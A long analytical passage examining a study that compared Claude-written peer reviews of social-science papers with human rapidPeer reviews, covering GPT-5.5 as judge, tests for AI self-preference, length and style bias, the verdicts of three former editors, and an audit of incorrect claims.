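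Swapping the order of the reviews corrects only for position bias, not for bias toward a review's length or style. If the judge favors long reviews, it will favor the same one in both orders.

### The overall result and the two missing pairs

GPT-5.5 chose the human review over the tuned AI's in only two of 268 comparisons, each in a different pair. Those two pairs were undecided, and the tuned AI won the other 132. The matched AI won all 134 pairs.

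| | Tuned AI | Matched AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the AI won overall | 132 | 134 |
| Pairs the human won overall | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided pairs | 2 | 0 |
| AI's win rate on sources | 100% | 62% |
| AI's mean rating (human mean: 6.0) | 8.7 | About 8.1 to 8.2 |

The matched ratings in the table are the averages for the newest and the oldest papers.

EconoTimes noticed that King and Worthington report the overall result as 132 AI wins in 132 decided pairs in the main text and a table, while the summary chart at the front of the paper appears to show 134 out of 134. King and Worthington don't explain the difference.

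The chart's overall result probably doesn't come from the matched condition, although the AI did win all 134 pairs there. King and Worthington describe the chart as showing the AI review ahead in 87 to 100 percent of pairs overall and in every area, but the matched AI was ahead in only 62 percent on sources. The area results must therefore come from the tuned reviews, and it would be odd to put an overall result from the other condition above them.

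The chart more likely shows a percentage of the decided pairs, while its caption refers to all of them. The caption, which Turner reproduces, mentions "134 pairs" and defines the percentage as the share of pairs in which the AI review ranks higher. The tuned AI won 100% of the decided pairs, and applying that percentage to all 134 pairs gives 134 wins. By the caption's definition, the figure should be 98.5%, or 132 out of 134.

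That is a guess, which King and Worthington could confirm or correct. Until they do, the best description of the tuned result is 132 wins, no losses and two undecided pairs, because they report those figures in both the text and the table. If there is a mistake, it is in the labeling. The human reviews won no pairs on either count.

### How to read a win rate near 100%

A win rate near 100% reflects a consistent preference, but not necessarily a strong one. Suppose the AI reviews were better by half a point on average, and their lead nearly always fell between 0.1 and 0.9 points. They would win more than 99% of the pairs. They would also win more than 99% if their lead averaged 2.7 points and nearly always fell between 0.5 and 4.9. If the leads follow a bell curve, the win rate depends only on the average lead divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the lead varies from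 paper to paper. A ratio above about 2.3 gives a win rate of 99% or more.

The lead may have been fairly large, because few pairs were undecided. When two reviews are nearly equal, a judge with even a slight bias toward one position will often change its choice when their order is swapped. GPT-5.5 did this in two tuned pairs and no matched pairs, so either it had almost no position bias or the reviews were rarely close.

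The ratings are more direct evidence. The tuned AI reviews averaged 8.7 and the human reviews 6.0. Claude already led the human experts by about two points without web searches or the prompt written for it, and adding both raised its average by only 0.5 or 0.6. The difference between the human and AI reviews was large, at least by GPT-5.5's standards.

But a point on this scale has no fixed meaning. An 8.7 is not "45% better" than a 6.0, and nobody has shown how much two extra points would help an author revise a paper. GPT-5.5 also produced both the ratings and the rankings. If it is biased toward some quality that AI reviews tend to have, it will pick those reviews too often and rate them too highly, so agreement between the two results doesn't rule out that bias.

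Ten of the AI reviews appear in two pairs each, so the 134 pairs provide slightly less information than 134 independent pairs would. If all 132 tuned wins were independent, they would rule out a true win rate below about 97.8% at the usual 5% level. With 122 wins, roughly one for each paper, that limit would fall only to about 97.6%.

Those limits indicate how reliably GPT-5.5 would prefer Claude's reviews on similar papers, not whether that preference is correct.

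### Where the AI's lead was largest

According to 新智元, the tuned AI won every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, and 99% of those on figures and tables. It won 92% of the comparisons on each of theory, framing and communication.

If those last three areas applied to every paper, 92% leaves about 11 pairs in each area that the AI did not win. Some may be undecided and some may be wins for the human, depending on how King and Worthington calculated the percentage. Human experts may plausibly do relatively well in these areas. Advice on theory and framing often depends on what readers in the field would find interesting, which an experienced scholar can judge well, while finding a weakness in a method depends more on patient, thorough reading. Still, the AI won by a wide margin in these areas, and the human reviewers did not win any of these papers overall.

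Human reviewers did best on sources against the matched AI, which failed to win 38% of those comparisons, though some of these may have been undecided. When the AI had web search and the tuned prompt, sources became one of its two largest leads, with its reviews averaging 9.55 and the human ones 4.73. The other was figures and tables, where the averages were 7.57 and 2.95. Both leads are well above the overall lead of 2.7 points, so the AI's lead in the other five areas was probably smaller. It averages about 1.9 points if the overall rating is roughly the plain average of all seven areas. An author who mainly wants advice on theory, methods or framing will probably see a smaller improvement than the overall ratings suggest.

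Many of the human reviews didn't discuss figures and tables, which affects how to interpret the human average of 2.95 in that area. Some reviewers must have overlooked them, but others, with two pages to fill, may have checked the figures, found nothing wrong and moved on to a more serious problem. A judge that scores each area separately will give such a review a very low mark for figures, even though the author has lost little. Even when a paper's only figure was a simple bar chart, a review that didn't mention it lost points.

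The same thing could happen in any area. Rating reviews by area rewards them for covering everything, and Claude, at its maximum reasoning setting, had no reason to skip a heading. Coverage is valuable, since an author would rather hear about a confusing table now than from a journal. But a correct diagnosis of the paper's main problem is more valuable, and an equally weighted average of seven ratings would count both the same.

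### The repeat with the manuscript

When GPT-5.5 made the overall ranking without the manuscript, it could judge whether a criticism was clear, specific and important if true, but it could not check whether the criticism was true.

King and Worthington note, citing Fichtl and colleagues (2026), that overall quality scores can be too high for AI reviews that are fluent but generic, or that have little basis in the manuscript. A generic review might recommend a larger sample, a clearer statement of the contribution and more attention to alternative explanations. Those suggestions suit many social science papers, and a judge that has not read the paper might rate them highly.

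So they had GPT-5.5 repeat the ranking with the full manuscript. Dolan reports that it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never preferred the human review in both orders, so any remaining pairs were undecided. This is nearly the same result as before. If Claude had been winning with criticisms that sounded good but did not fit the papers, it should have lost a noticeable number of pairs once the judge could read the papers.

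This is good evidence against the idea that the AI reviews were generic, but weaker evidence that they were accurate. Even with the manuscript, a judge can choose mostly by how persuasive the reviews are, because picking the better of two reviews doesn't require checking every statement. King and Worthington checked individual claims against the manuscripts in a separate test.

Reading the manuscript also can't settle every disagreement between a reviewer and an author. Suppose a reviewer who has done fieldwork in the same country warns that people there rarely answer a certain survey question honestly. Nothing in the manuscript would confirm this, and the published literature might not either. The author would probably find the warning the most useful sentence in the review, but GPT-5.5 might treat it as an unsupported opinion. People hire experts for this kind of comment, and this judge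 was poorly placed to reward it. How often the rapidPeer reviewers made such comments is unknown.

### Who chose the seven areas

Erz also objects that nobody checked the dimensions of comparison, which an AI model drew up, against a list made by people. This would be a serious problem if the model had invented the criteria from nothing, because it might have chosen qualities in which AI reviews usually do well. The choice of criteria would then partly explain the AI's lead in every area.

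Other evidence suggests that the areas came from rapidPeer. Dolan describes them as the service's own evaluation areas. In King and Worthington's description of the research design, the AI only decided which topics were relevant to each paper. The early guidelines in the anonymous Freelancer advert have questions on the same seven subjects, so the people who ran the service had apparently decided what a review should cover long before the study.

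The objection probably still has some basis. Erz relies on other scholars' readings of the appendix, including Per Engzell's and Lauren Donohue's. They may have found that a model condensed the current 13-point guidelines into seven headings or wrote the definitions that the judge used. Either would give a model some influence over the scoring, but much less than the power to decide what counts as a good review.

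Erz also regrets the lack of any statistic, such as Cohen's kappa, for how well humans and the model would agree on the dimensions. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and GPT-5.5 each decide which areas apply to a set of papers, and each says "applies" 90% of the time. They would agree on 82% of the decisions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agreed on 91%, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is only moderate agreement. King and Worthington should have done a check like this, which would have taken little work on even 20 or 30 papers.

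The choice of areas probably did not reverse the result. The AI reviews had the higher average rating in all seven, so they would still come out ahead on average if some areas were removed or counted double. The list could have decided the outcome only if it left out something the human reviewers did better.

The most plausible omission from the seven headings is a sense of proportion. A reviewer who recognizes that one assumption could invalidate the whole paper, and spends two pages on it, may help the author more than a reviewer who makes good points under every heading. None of the headings covers choosing what to leave out. The overall ranking could in principle reflect this, and GPT-5.5 preferred the AI there too. But King and Worthington had it evaluate the reviews only on the listed topics, and if it kept to them in the overall ranking, a short review about the right problem would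 have been at a disadvantage there too.

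## Whether the AI judge was biased, and what three former editors chose

Language models sometimes prefer text that another language model wrote, even when people don't, so critics have reason to distrust GPT-5.5's preference for Claude's reviews. GPT-5.5 may have chosen them because it favors AI writing styles, or because the two models tend to treat similar things as flaws in a research paper.

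A preference for AI writing is the easier of these to test, because researchers can change a review's wording while keeping its arguments and see whether the judge's verdict changes. They can't test this way for a shared standard of what matters in a paper, because that standard affects which arguments the review contains. To find out whether GPT-5.5 and Claude shared a mistaken standard for a good review, King and Worthington needed human judges, and they had three former editors.

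### How strongly models prefer AI text

As evidence of this bias, King and Worthington cite a study by Walter Laurito and colleagues, first posted as *AI-AI Bias* (2024) and published in the journal PNAS in 2025. Laurito's team collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models, including GPT-4, describe the same items. Each model then chose between the human description and an AI one, seeing every pair in both orders.

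Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. Laurito and colleagues warned that such models might discriminate "against humans in general" if used to make economic or institutional decisions.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reexamines these results to test whether each model especially favored its own writing. The table shows how often a model chose the AI text.

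| Text | When judging its own text | When judging another model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 79% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 62% |
| Film summaries | 67% | 62% |

Across all three kinds of text, models favored their own writing by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin calculated that the data were sufficient to detect a five-point preference 97% of the time, so any special preference for their own text was probably smaller than that. Their preference for AI text in general was much larger.

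Using a judge from a different company, as King and Worthington did, therefore guards against a problem that was at most small in these data, but not against the larger problem of preferences that all the models share.

The measured bias also seems too small to explain the result. Abstracts are the closest of the three to academic reviews, and models chose the AI version only about 61% of the time. Suppose the human and AI reviews were equally good and GPT-5.5 had the same 61% preference for AI text. If its choices in the two orders were independent, the AI review would win both in about 50 of the 134 pairs (0.61 × 0.61 ≈ 0.37). If the order never affected its choice, the AI review would win about 82. It actually won at least 132.

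With a 95% preference, the strongest that any model showed for GPT-4's product descriptions, the same calculation gives 121 to 127 wins. So a very strong bias could produce most of the Harvard result without any difference in quality, but a bias like the one for abstracts could not. The models in that experiment are old and the texts were short, so GPT-5.5's bias could be weaker or stronger, and King and Worthington had to test it directly.

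### How alike AI reviewers are

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI reviewers notice the same things. They started with all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. An AI detector had labeled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated.

The researchers turned each review into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meaning and wording get similar numbers. They then measured how close the lists were on a scale where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if AI wrote them and 0.467 if humans did, a small difference of 0.29 standard deviations.

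The difference was much larger in their own test on 60 of the papers, which used AI reviewing agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. The gap widened to 1.9 standard deviations when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so the summaries at the start of the reviews don't explain it. The AI reviewers also reused stock phrases. Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

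The AI reviewers' scores were also more like each other than like the humans' scores. The correlation was 0.49 between two AI reviewers and 0.15 between an AI reviewer and the humans. Squaring these correlations shows that one AI's scores account for 24% of the variation in another's, but only 2% of the variation in the humans'. The second figure is low partly because human reviewers often score the same paper so differently that nothing could match their scores closely. But the AI reviewers evidently had something in common that the human reviewers did not share.

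In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) relies on this work to object to the Harvard study's use of one AI model to judge another's reviews, arguing that AIs think alike. But Baumann and colleagues studied models that review papers and never had a model choose between two reviews. It is a reasonable guess that a model that would have made the same criticisms as Claude will also rate them highly. Żatuchin describes a related result from an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who gave models a question along with two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. The models relied more on the passages they had written themselves, by about 15 percentage points. But a model's own passage also repeats the answer it would have given without the passage, so the experiment could not separate a model's preference for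 its own writing from a preference for agreement.

### Rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style

To test whether the judge, GPT-5.5, favored AI style, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style without changing their arguments. If GPT-5.5 favored that style, the rewritten reviews should have received higher ratings and won some comparisons. According to 新智元, they won none, and their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87.

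Baumann and colleagues made a similar change to research papers by having a model rewrite them without any new research, and AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. They also gave the model an AI review of each paper, so it may have fixed some of the faults that AI reviewers look for. Even so, AI models that evaluate academic text can respond to presentation. If rewriting had raised the human reviews' scores by the same 0.45 points, they would still have been far behind the tuned AI reviews, which averaged 8.7.

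Claude may have made the human reviews worse by rewriting them, because a model can easily turn an expert's sharp, specific remark into a bland one. If GPT-5.5 gave higher scores for the new style but lower scores for the lost detail, the two effects could have canceled out and left the average almost unchanged. King and Worthington could check this by having people compare some of the original reviews with the rewritten ones. Such an exact cancellation would be quite a coincidence, though, and a hidden style bonus would have to be worth more than two points to account for the AI's lead.

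Rewriting a text also doesn't always remove the preference for AI text. Żatuchin cites research by Chen and colleagues on models that favor their own answers. When the researchers rewrote both answers in one style, this favoritism shrank by only a third to a half, so the judges apparently also liked something in the content.

One possible reason is that AI judges favor text that is predictable to a model. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges gave higher scores to such text, which is said to have low perplexity, no matter who wrote it. When Claude rewrites a human review, the wording becomes more predictable, but an unusual idea may not. If so, reviews by experts with original ideas would be the most likely to be scored lower. This is speculation, and nobody has tested it on the rapidPeer reviews.

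### Comparing reviews of similar length

AI judges may also favor long reviews. Many of rapidPeer's reviewers probably stopped soon after reaching the minimum of about two pages, while Claude had no reason to be brief. King and Worthington therefore looked separately at the 44 pairs in which the reviews had similar word counts, and the AI review won in all of them.

The AI won all 44 comparisons, which rules out a true win rate below about 93% for pairs like these at the usual 95% confidence level. So length can't be the main reason for the AI's success. This test may even have been harder for the AI than the main comparison, because a human review as long as Claude's probably comes from an unusually diligent reviewer.

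Matching the word counts doesn't control for how the reviews used their space. Claude might cover ten problems in the two pages that a person spends on one. If GPT-5.5 scores coverage above depth, it could still favor Claude's review when both are the same length.

### Swapping the models' roles

King and Worthington also tested whether the result depended on this pair of models. 新智元 reports that they alternated Claude and GPT as reviewer and judge in 416 comparisons. The AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model was judging, and the human review usually came last or close to last out of five.

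So the result did not come from a bias unique to GPT-5.5 that happened to favor Claude. If it had, the human reviews should have done much better when Claude was the judge. But both judges were AI models, and a bias they share would affect both sets of results.

### The bias that these tests can't exclude

Each of the tests deals with a particular suspicion.

| Test | What it makes unlikely as the main explanation |
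|---|---|
| Judge from another company | The judge favors its own writing |
| Claude and GPT swap roles | One judge has an odd taste |
| Human reviews in AI style | The judge favors AI wording |
| Reviews of similar length | The judge favors longer reviews |

None of these tests can show whether Claude and GPT-5.5 share a mistaken standard for what a good review contains. Suppose both models favor reviews that request several robustness checks, list alternative explanations and comment on every table. Claude would write such reviews and GPT-5.5 would rate them highly. If a human expert thought the paper asked the wrong question and spent two pages on how to ask a better one, the expert's review would lose every time, because the models' standard differs from the expert's view of what the author needs to hear. Having Claude rewrite the expert's review in AI style, making the two reviews the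 same length or switching which model is the judge wouldn't change the result.

The similarity of AI reviews in the ICLR experiment makes this possibility realistic, since that experiment involved models from the same two companies. But the similarity doesn't show that the models' shared view is wrong. If AI reviewers are more thorough than people, their reviews will be more alike because they will find more of the same real problems.

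Baumann and colleagues have some evidence that the AI reviewers were missing something. For the 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review, they checked how well the average scores predicted which papers the conference accepted. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. But the people who made those decisions may have trusted the human reviews more, in which case the human scores partly caused the outcome they were predicting. How well scores predict acceptance also doesn't show how much the reviews help authors.

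More AI judges, even from many companies, would not help much here, because the best way to find out whether a group of similar judges is wrong is to ask someone outside the group.

### What the three editors did

King and Worthington picked ten review pairs at random and asked three former editors of leading journals to each judge all ten independently. According to Dolan, the editors saw the two reviews in each pair side by side on a website that hid who had written them. Turner adds that they didn't know one of the two came from an AI model. They may have guessed, since many academics can now recognize AI prose, but nobody had told them to look for it.

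The three former editors chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments, or 87%. This is the study's best evidence against the claim that the AI judge was biased toward AI reviews. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, every model chose GPT-4's text most of the time, while people chose it about a third of the time. If GPT-5.5 had chosen the AI reviews for reasons that don't matter to people, the editors should have chosen them about half the time or less.

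GPT-5.5 chose the human review over the tuned AI's in only 2 of 268 comparisons, or less than 1%, while the editors chose the human review 13% of the time. Some of that difference could come from GPT-5.5's bias, and some from human inconsistency, since a person reading ten pairs of detailed reviews of unfamiliar papers will sometimes pick the worse one. We therefore can't tell from the 13% how many of the human reviews were better.

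Times Higher Education reports that King and Worthington gave the editors the same rapidPeer criteria to judge by that they gave GPT-5.5. This makes the two results easier to compare, but it makes the editors' choices a weaker check on the criteria themselves. An editor who prefers one deep criticism to ten good suggestions might still have followed the instructions and chosen the more complete review.

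### Which AI reviews the editors saw

The editors probably saw the tuned reviews. The best clue is the chart at the front of the paper, which shows the editors' overall choices next to the AI judge's and above the results for the seven review areas. King and Worthington say the chart shows the AI ahead in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, and 87 percent is the editors' figure. The area results come from the tuned reviews, since the matched AI did much worse on sources. It would be strange to show the editors' opinion of one set of reviews beside the AI judge's opinion of another without saying so.

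The clue is good but not conclusive evidence that the editors saw the tuned reviews, and King and Worthington could confirm which reviews they used. If the editors did see the tuned reviews, no human judge compared the matched reviews with the human ones. The matched AI's 134 wins would depend entirely on GPT-5.5's judgments, although the matched condition is the better test of the reviewers themselves.

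The references in the tuned reviews may also have impressed the editors. The tuned AI won every comparison on sources, and an editor doesn't need to read a manuscript to notice that a review recommends many relevant articles. Some of those articles may have been published after the human reviewer had finished. The editors might therefore have chosen the matched AI reviews less than 87% of the time, though there is no way to tell how much less.

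### How much 26 out of 30 can show

If the 30 judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the editors' true rate of choosing the AI review would run from about 70% to 95%. This interval uses the Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula when samples are small or percentages are near 100%. Editors with no preference would choose the AI review at least 26 times out of 30 only about once in 34,000 attempts.

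But the judgments are not independent, because all three editors judged the same ten pairs. If one of the human reviews were terrible, all three would reject it, and that one bad review would count as three pieces of evidence. The uncertainty is therefore larger than it would be if the judgments were independent.

The published figures roughly show how the editors voted. 新智元 reports that one editor chose the AI review all ten times, so all four votes for human reviews came from the other two. It also reports that the editors agreed 80% of the time. This could mean the average agreement between two editors or the share of review pairs on which all three agreed, and each meaning fits only one pattern of votes.

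| Meaning of 80% agreement | All three chose the AI | Two chose the AI, one the human | One chose the AI, two the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two editors | 7 pairs | 2 pairs | 1 pair |
| Share of pairs on which all three agreed | 8 pairs | 0 pairs | 2 pairs |

So most of the editors preferred the AI review in eight or nine of the ten pairs. If we count each pair only once, the 95% interval is about 49% to 94% for eight wins and about 60% to 98% for nine. These intervals are somewhat too wide, because three opinions about a pair provide more information than one. But they also leave out the uncertainty from having only three editors, two of whom were less enthusiastic about the AI reviews than the third. The results are good evidence that these editors preferred the AI reviews, but weaker evidence that other editors would do so 87% of the time.

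新智元 emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other. That 87% is the same 26 out of 30 choices in favor of the AI review. GPT-5.5 must have chosen the AI review in all ten pairs, so an editor agreed with it whenever they chose the AI review. The figure adds no new evidence that the AI judge is reliable.

If 80% is the average agreement between two editors, it is only slightly higher than we would expect by chance. Two people who each chose the AI review 87% of the time, regardless of its contents, would agree about 77% of the time (0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13). The editors all favored the AI reviews, but they mostly didn't agree on which human reviews were the exceptions. This suggests that many of their votes for human reviews were matters of taste or mistakes.

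King and Worthington could have learned more from the same amount of work by giving each editor a different set of ten pairs. They could not have measured how well the editors agreed, but they would have had 30 pairs instead of ten, and the interval of 70% to 95% would have been about right.

### Judging a review without reading the paper

The editors read only the reviews. Li argues that people who have not read a paper as closely as its authors or a dedicated reviewer can't really evaluate a review's scientific depth. An editor in this position can tell whether a review is clear, specific and polite, and whether its suggestions sound practical, but not whether it has missed the paper's worst problem.

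Seeing the two reviews side by side would have helped a little. If only the human reviewer warned of a fatal flaw, the editor would know that there might be one, but not whether it was real. A confident reviewer who had misunderstood the paper would look much the same as one who had understood it better than anyone else.

King and Worthington have a partial answer, since GPT-5.5 preferred the AI reviews about as consistently when it had the full manuscripts. They can also point out that editors without the manuscripts would have missed mistakes in both the human and the AI reviews. When they checked reviews for incorrect claims, they found about three times as many in the human reviews as in the matched AI reviews. Editors who had read the papers would have noticed some of these, and the human reviews would probably have lost more votes than the AI ones.

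These answers don't fully meet the objection. GPT-5.5 had the manuscripts but may apply the same standards as Claude for what a review should contain. The editors probably have standards less like Claude's, but they didn't have the manuscripts. No person who knew a paper well compared its two reviews, though such a person might have agreed with everyone else.

There is also no evidence that the editors were unaffected by length and style. King and Worthington tested both with GPT-5.5, so the results are little evidence about people. Only about a third of all the pairs had reviews of similar length, so the editors would have seen about three such pairs among their ten. A long, orderly and fluent review may well impress people who can't check whether it is right.

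### Whether the editors knew the subjects

Erz reports a related objection from other scholars, who saw strong signs that the people King and Worthington consulted were not experts in the papers' topics. This is very likely true of the editors for most of the pairs, because rapidPeer takes papers from across the social sciences, and no three people could be specialists in the topics of ten papers drawn at random from that range.

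Former editors do have relevant experience, however. Journal editors regularly handle papers outside their own specialty and have to decide which reviewer to believe. The task in the study was harder than their usual one, because they normally have the paper itself and often two or three reviews of it. But the task was still familiar, and they have probably read more reviews than almost any specialist.

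How much the objection matters depends on how people choose between reviews when they don't know the subject. If they guess, the AI's share of the choices moves toward 50%, and experts would have chosen the AI review more than 87% of the time. If they go by how polished and complete a review looks, the AI's share rises, and experts might have chosen it less often. Both probably happened to some extent. The second is more worrying because a preference for reviews that look thorough could easily produce 26 out of 30 choices for the AI, and guessing is unlikely to.

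rapidPeer is well placed to find out. For its next 50 or 100 submissions, it could send each author a human review and an AI review without saying which is which, and ask the author to choose the more useful one after revising the paper. Authors have their own biases, including a dislike of reviews that ask for a lot of work, but they know the paper and the subject. By Li's count, only a handful of earlier studies have used authors or reviewers as judges, and their results are mixed.

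## Incorrect claims and invented sources

A review can be judged better than another and still be wrong about the paper, so King and Worthington compared statements in the reviews with the manuscripts. They separately looked up the articles the AI cited.

### How a weak review can get a high score

King and Worthington cite *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) on inflated quality scores. In that study, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues had three AI models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and the original manuscripts of 31 papers that *Nature Communications* later published. GPT-5 then read each manuscript with one review at a time and scored the review's quality from 1 to 7. The researchers also compared the ratings that reviewers gave to accepted and rejected ICLR papers.

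| Reviewer | Quality of the review, according to GPT-5 | Mean rating of accepted papers | Mean rating of rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.5 | 5.18 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3 | 5.8 | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 | 3.5 | 8.00 | 8.03 |

GPT-5 scored Qwen3's reviews more than two points above the human ones, although Qwen3 rated accepted and rejected papers almost the same. Llama 4 used phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of its 50 reviews, compared with 44 of the 192 human reviews, but GPT-5 scored its reviews about the same as the human ones. GPT-5 also judged its own reviews, which may have raised their score of 6.7 but can't explain Qwen3's 5.8.

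This makes one of the Harvard checks less reassuring, the one in which GPT-5.5 had the manuscripts and still preferred Claude's reviews. GPT-5 had the manuscripts too, and it gave high marks to a reviewer that could hardly tell strong papers from weak ones. But a reviewer with poor judgment about acceptance can still give an author useful comments, and rapidPeer doesn't ask its reviewers for a verdict.

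GPT-5, the best of the three reviewers, referred to specific figures, tables and sections more often than the humans did. On the ICLR papers, it raised 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had found, while a single human raised 27% of those that the others had found. But its typical review contained 36 concerns, compared with 11 in the typical human review. When Fichtl and colleagues allowed each side the same number of concerns, GPT-5 did about as well as the humans. They did not test whether the many concerns that only the AI raised were correct, and they warn that someone has to verify them.

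### How King and Worthington checked the claims

新智元 reports that for the claim audit, the researchers split the human reviews and the matched AI reviews into separate statements and hid who had written them. An AI model, which the article does not name, then checked each statement against the manuscript.

Splitting comments into single claims matters because reviewers often put facts and opinions in the same sentence. A reviewer might write that a paper has excellent data but ignores income, which makes its main result doubtful. A checker can look up whether the analysis includes income, but the rest is opinion. *Peerify* (2026) describes a system that also splits comments this way before looking for evidence. Ghorbanpour, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) note in *Peerispect* that reviewers frequently make subjective or rhetorical claims, so many comments cannot be checked even after they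 are split.

King and Worthington counted a claim as incorrect only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. They counted a claim as unverifiable if the manuscript didn't contain enough evidence to tell whether it was correct. In the table below, the first example comes from 新智元 and the other two are invented.

| Claim in a review | What the manuscript contains | Verdict | Counts as an error |
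|---|---|---|---|
| The paper has no robustness checks | Robustness checks in Section 5 | Incorrect | Yes |
| The survey covers only one country | A survey of one country | Correct | No |
| People in this region rarely report their income honestly | Nothing on the subject | Unverifiable | No |

Peerify has a fourth label for claims that the manuscript partly supports. The Harvard figures include no such category, so a partly supported claim has to count either as an error or as no error.

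### What they found

| | Human reviews | AI reviews, matched condition |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of claims | 956 | 1,039 |
| Incorrect | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one incorrect claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The AI's error rate was about a third of the human rate (5.5% versus 15.9%). If every assessment were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 8 to 13 percentage points. The true interval is wider because claims from the same review are not fully independent, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

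The human errors were spread widely across reviews, so a few careless reviewers can't account for them either. At least one of the 152 errors appeared in 64% of the human reviews, only a little below the figure of about 71% expected if the errors had fallen at random among the human claims. This is surprising for paid experts who had agreed to read the whole paper, though it is easy to miss a paragraph in a long manuscript.

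### Why there are more assessments than AI claims

The 1,039 assessments of AI claims cover only 959 distinct claims, according to EconoTimes. This is probably because ten papers had two human reviews but only one matched AI review. If the researchers audited the reviews pair by pair, they assessed the claims in those ten AI reviews twice.

The 80 extra assessments come to eight for each of the ten reviews, close to the average of 7.7 distinct claims across the 124 AI reviews. The double counting has little effect on the AI's error rate, which would be 57 out of 959, or 5.9%, even if all 57 errors were in different claims.

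The human reviews averaged 7.1 assessed claims, nearly as many as the AI reviews, even though Claude's reviews were probably longer in most pairs. The researchers may have taken only a limited number of claims from each review, or suggestions that can't be marked true or false may have made up a larger share of Claude's reviews.

If these figures cover only some of each review's claims, a full AI review could contain more errors than they suggest. For example, if Claude's full review made 20 checkable claims and the human's made seven, each would contain about 1.1 errors at the measured rates. The AI's individual claims would still be more reliable, but the paper's author would have to correct or ignore as many mistakes. The percentages of reviews with at least one error would then understate the problem for the longer reviews.

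### Trivial and serious errors

King and Worthington's error rate weights all incorrect claims equally. In a hypothetical example, one reviewer writes that a survey had 1,200 respondents when the manuscript gives 1,250. Another writes that the authors failed to account for income, so their main finding is probably false, when the main analysis does account for it. Each counts as one error, but the authors can ignore the first, while they may spend days answering the second or lose confidence in the rest of the review.

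The AI's lower error rate would be misleading if its errors were usually more serious. If all 57 of its errors were serious and only a third of the humans' 152 were, the rates of serious errors would be almost the same, at 5.5% for the AI and 5.3% for the humans. There is no particular reason to expect such a difference. Someone could settle this by grading all 209 errors by how much trouble they would cause an author, which might take a few days.

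### Claims that nobody can verify

Unverifiable claims count toward the total number of claims but not as errors, so they lower the error rate. If a reviewer makes 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong and 50 are unverifiable, the error rate is 10%, but it is 20% among the verifiable claims.

Unverifiable claims could not easily account for the AI's lower error rate. Even if every human claim were verifiable, about 680 of the 1,039 AI assessments would have to be unverifiable for the AI's error rate among verifiable claims to reach the humans' 15.9%. Counting unverifiable claims may also favor the humans, because experts probably make more claims from experience that a manuscript can't confirm.

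The rule rewards vagueness, because generic advice rarely contains anything that the manuscript contradicts. King and Worthington present the audit as their test for generic or poorly grounded reviews, but it is much better at catching wrong statements than empty ones. Reporting the share of claims that the manuscript positively supported would have helped, since a generic review would score badly on that measure.

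### When the expert is right and the manuscript is wrong

A strict checker could mark a reviewer's correct claim as incorrect because the manuscript contradicts it. For example, a manuscript might say that a dataset covers every election since 1990, and a reviewer who has used the dataset might correctly write that it leaves out local elections before 2000. That correction may be the most valuable comment in the review.

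The definition therefore works well for misreadings but badly for corrections. It probably penalizes human experts more often, since they have worked with the data and methods themselves, although a model can also know of an error from its training. For the human error rate to fall to the AI's, about 100 of the 152 errors would have to be such corrections. That seems far too many, because most review comments are about what the author did or failed to do, and the manuscript is the right authority on that.

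The human reviewers may have lost a few more points because of loose phrasing. An expert who writes that a paper doesn't address an alternative explanation may mean that it doesn't address it adequately. When someone reads that sentence outside its paragraph, a single line in the manuscript is enough to refute it. Claude tends to qualify its statements, so it would probably lose fewer points this way.

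### Whether an AI model can check the claims

An AI model did the checking, so a preference for AI-written text could have affected these verdicts too. But the checker had much less room for preference than the AI judge, because it was answering factual questions, such as whether Section 5 reports a robustness check, and the answers don't depend on how well the review is written.

King and Worthington also tested the checker by inserting 258 false statements into the reviews, each made by changing a few words to reverse the meaning. The checker caught all of them and rejected none of 258 true statements. In a separate test, people rechecked 90 of the checker's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the checker had wrongly marked a claim of Claude's as incorrect, so these errors did not favor Claude.

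These results are good, and they fit with AI models' recent progress at finding errors in papers that evaluate public policies. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, while the best model in July 2026 found 99%.

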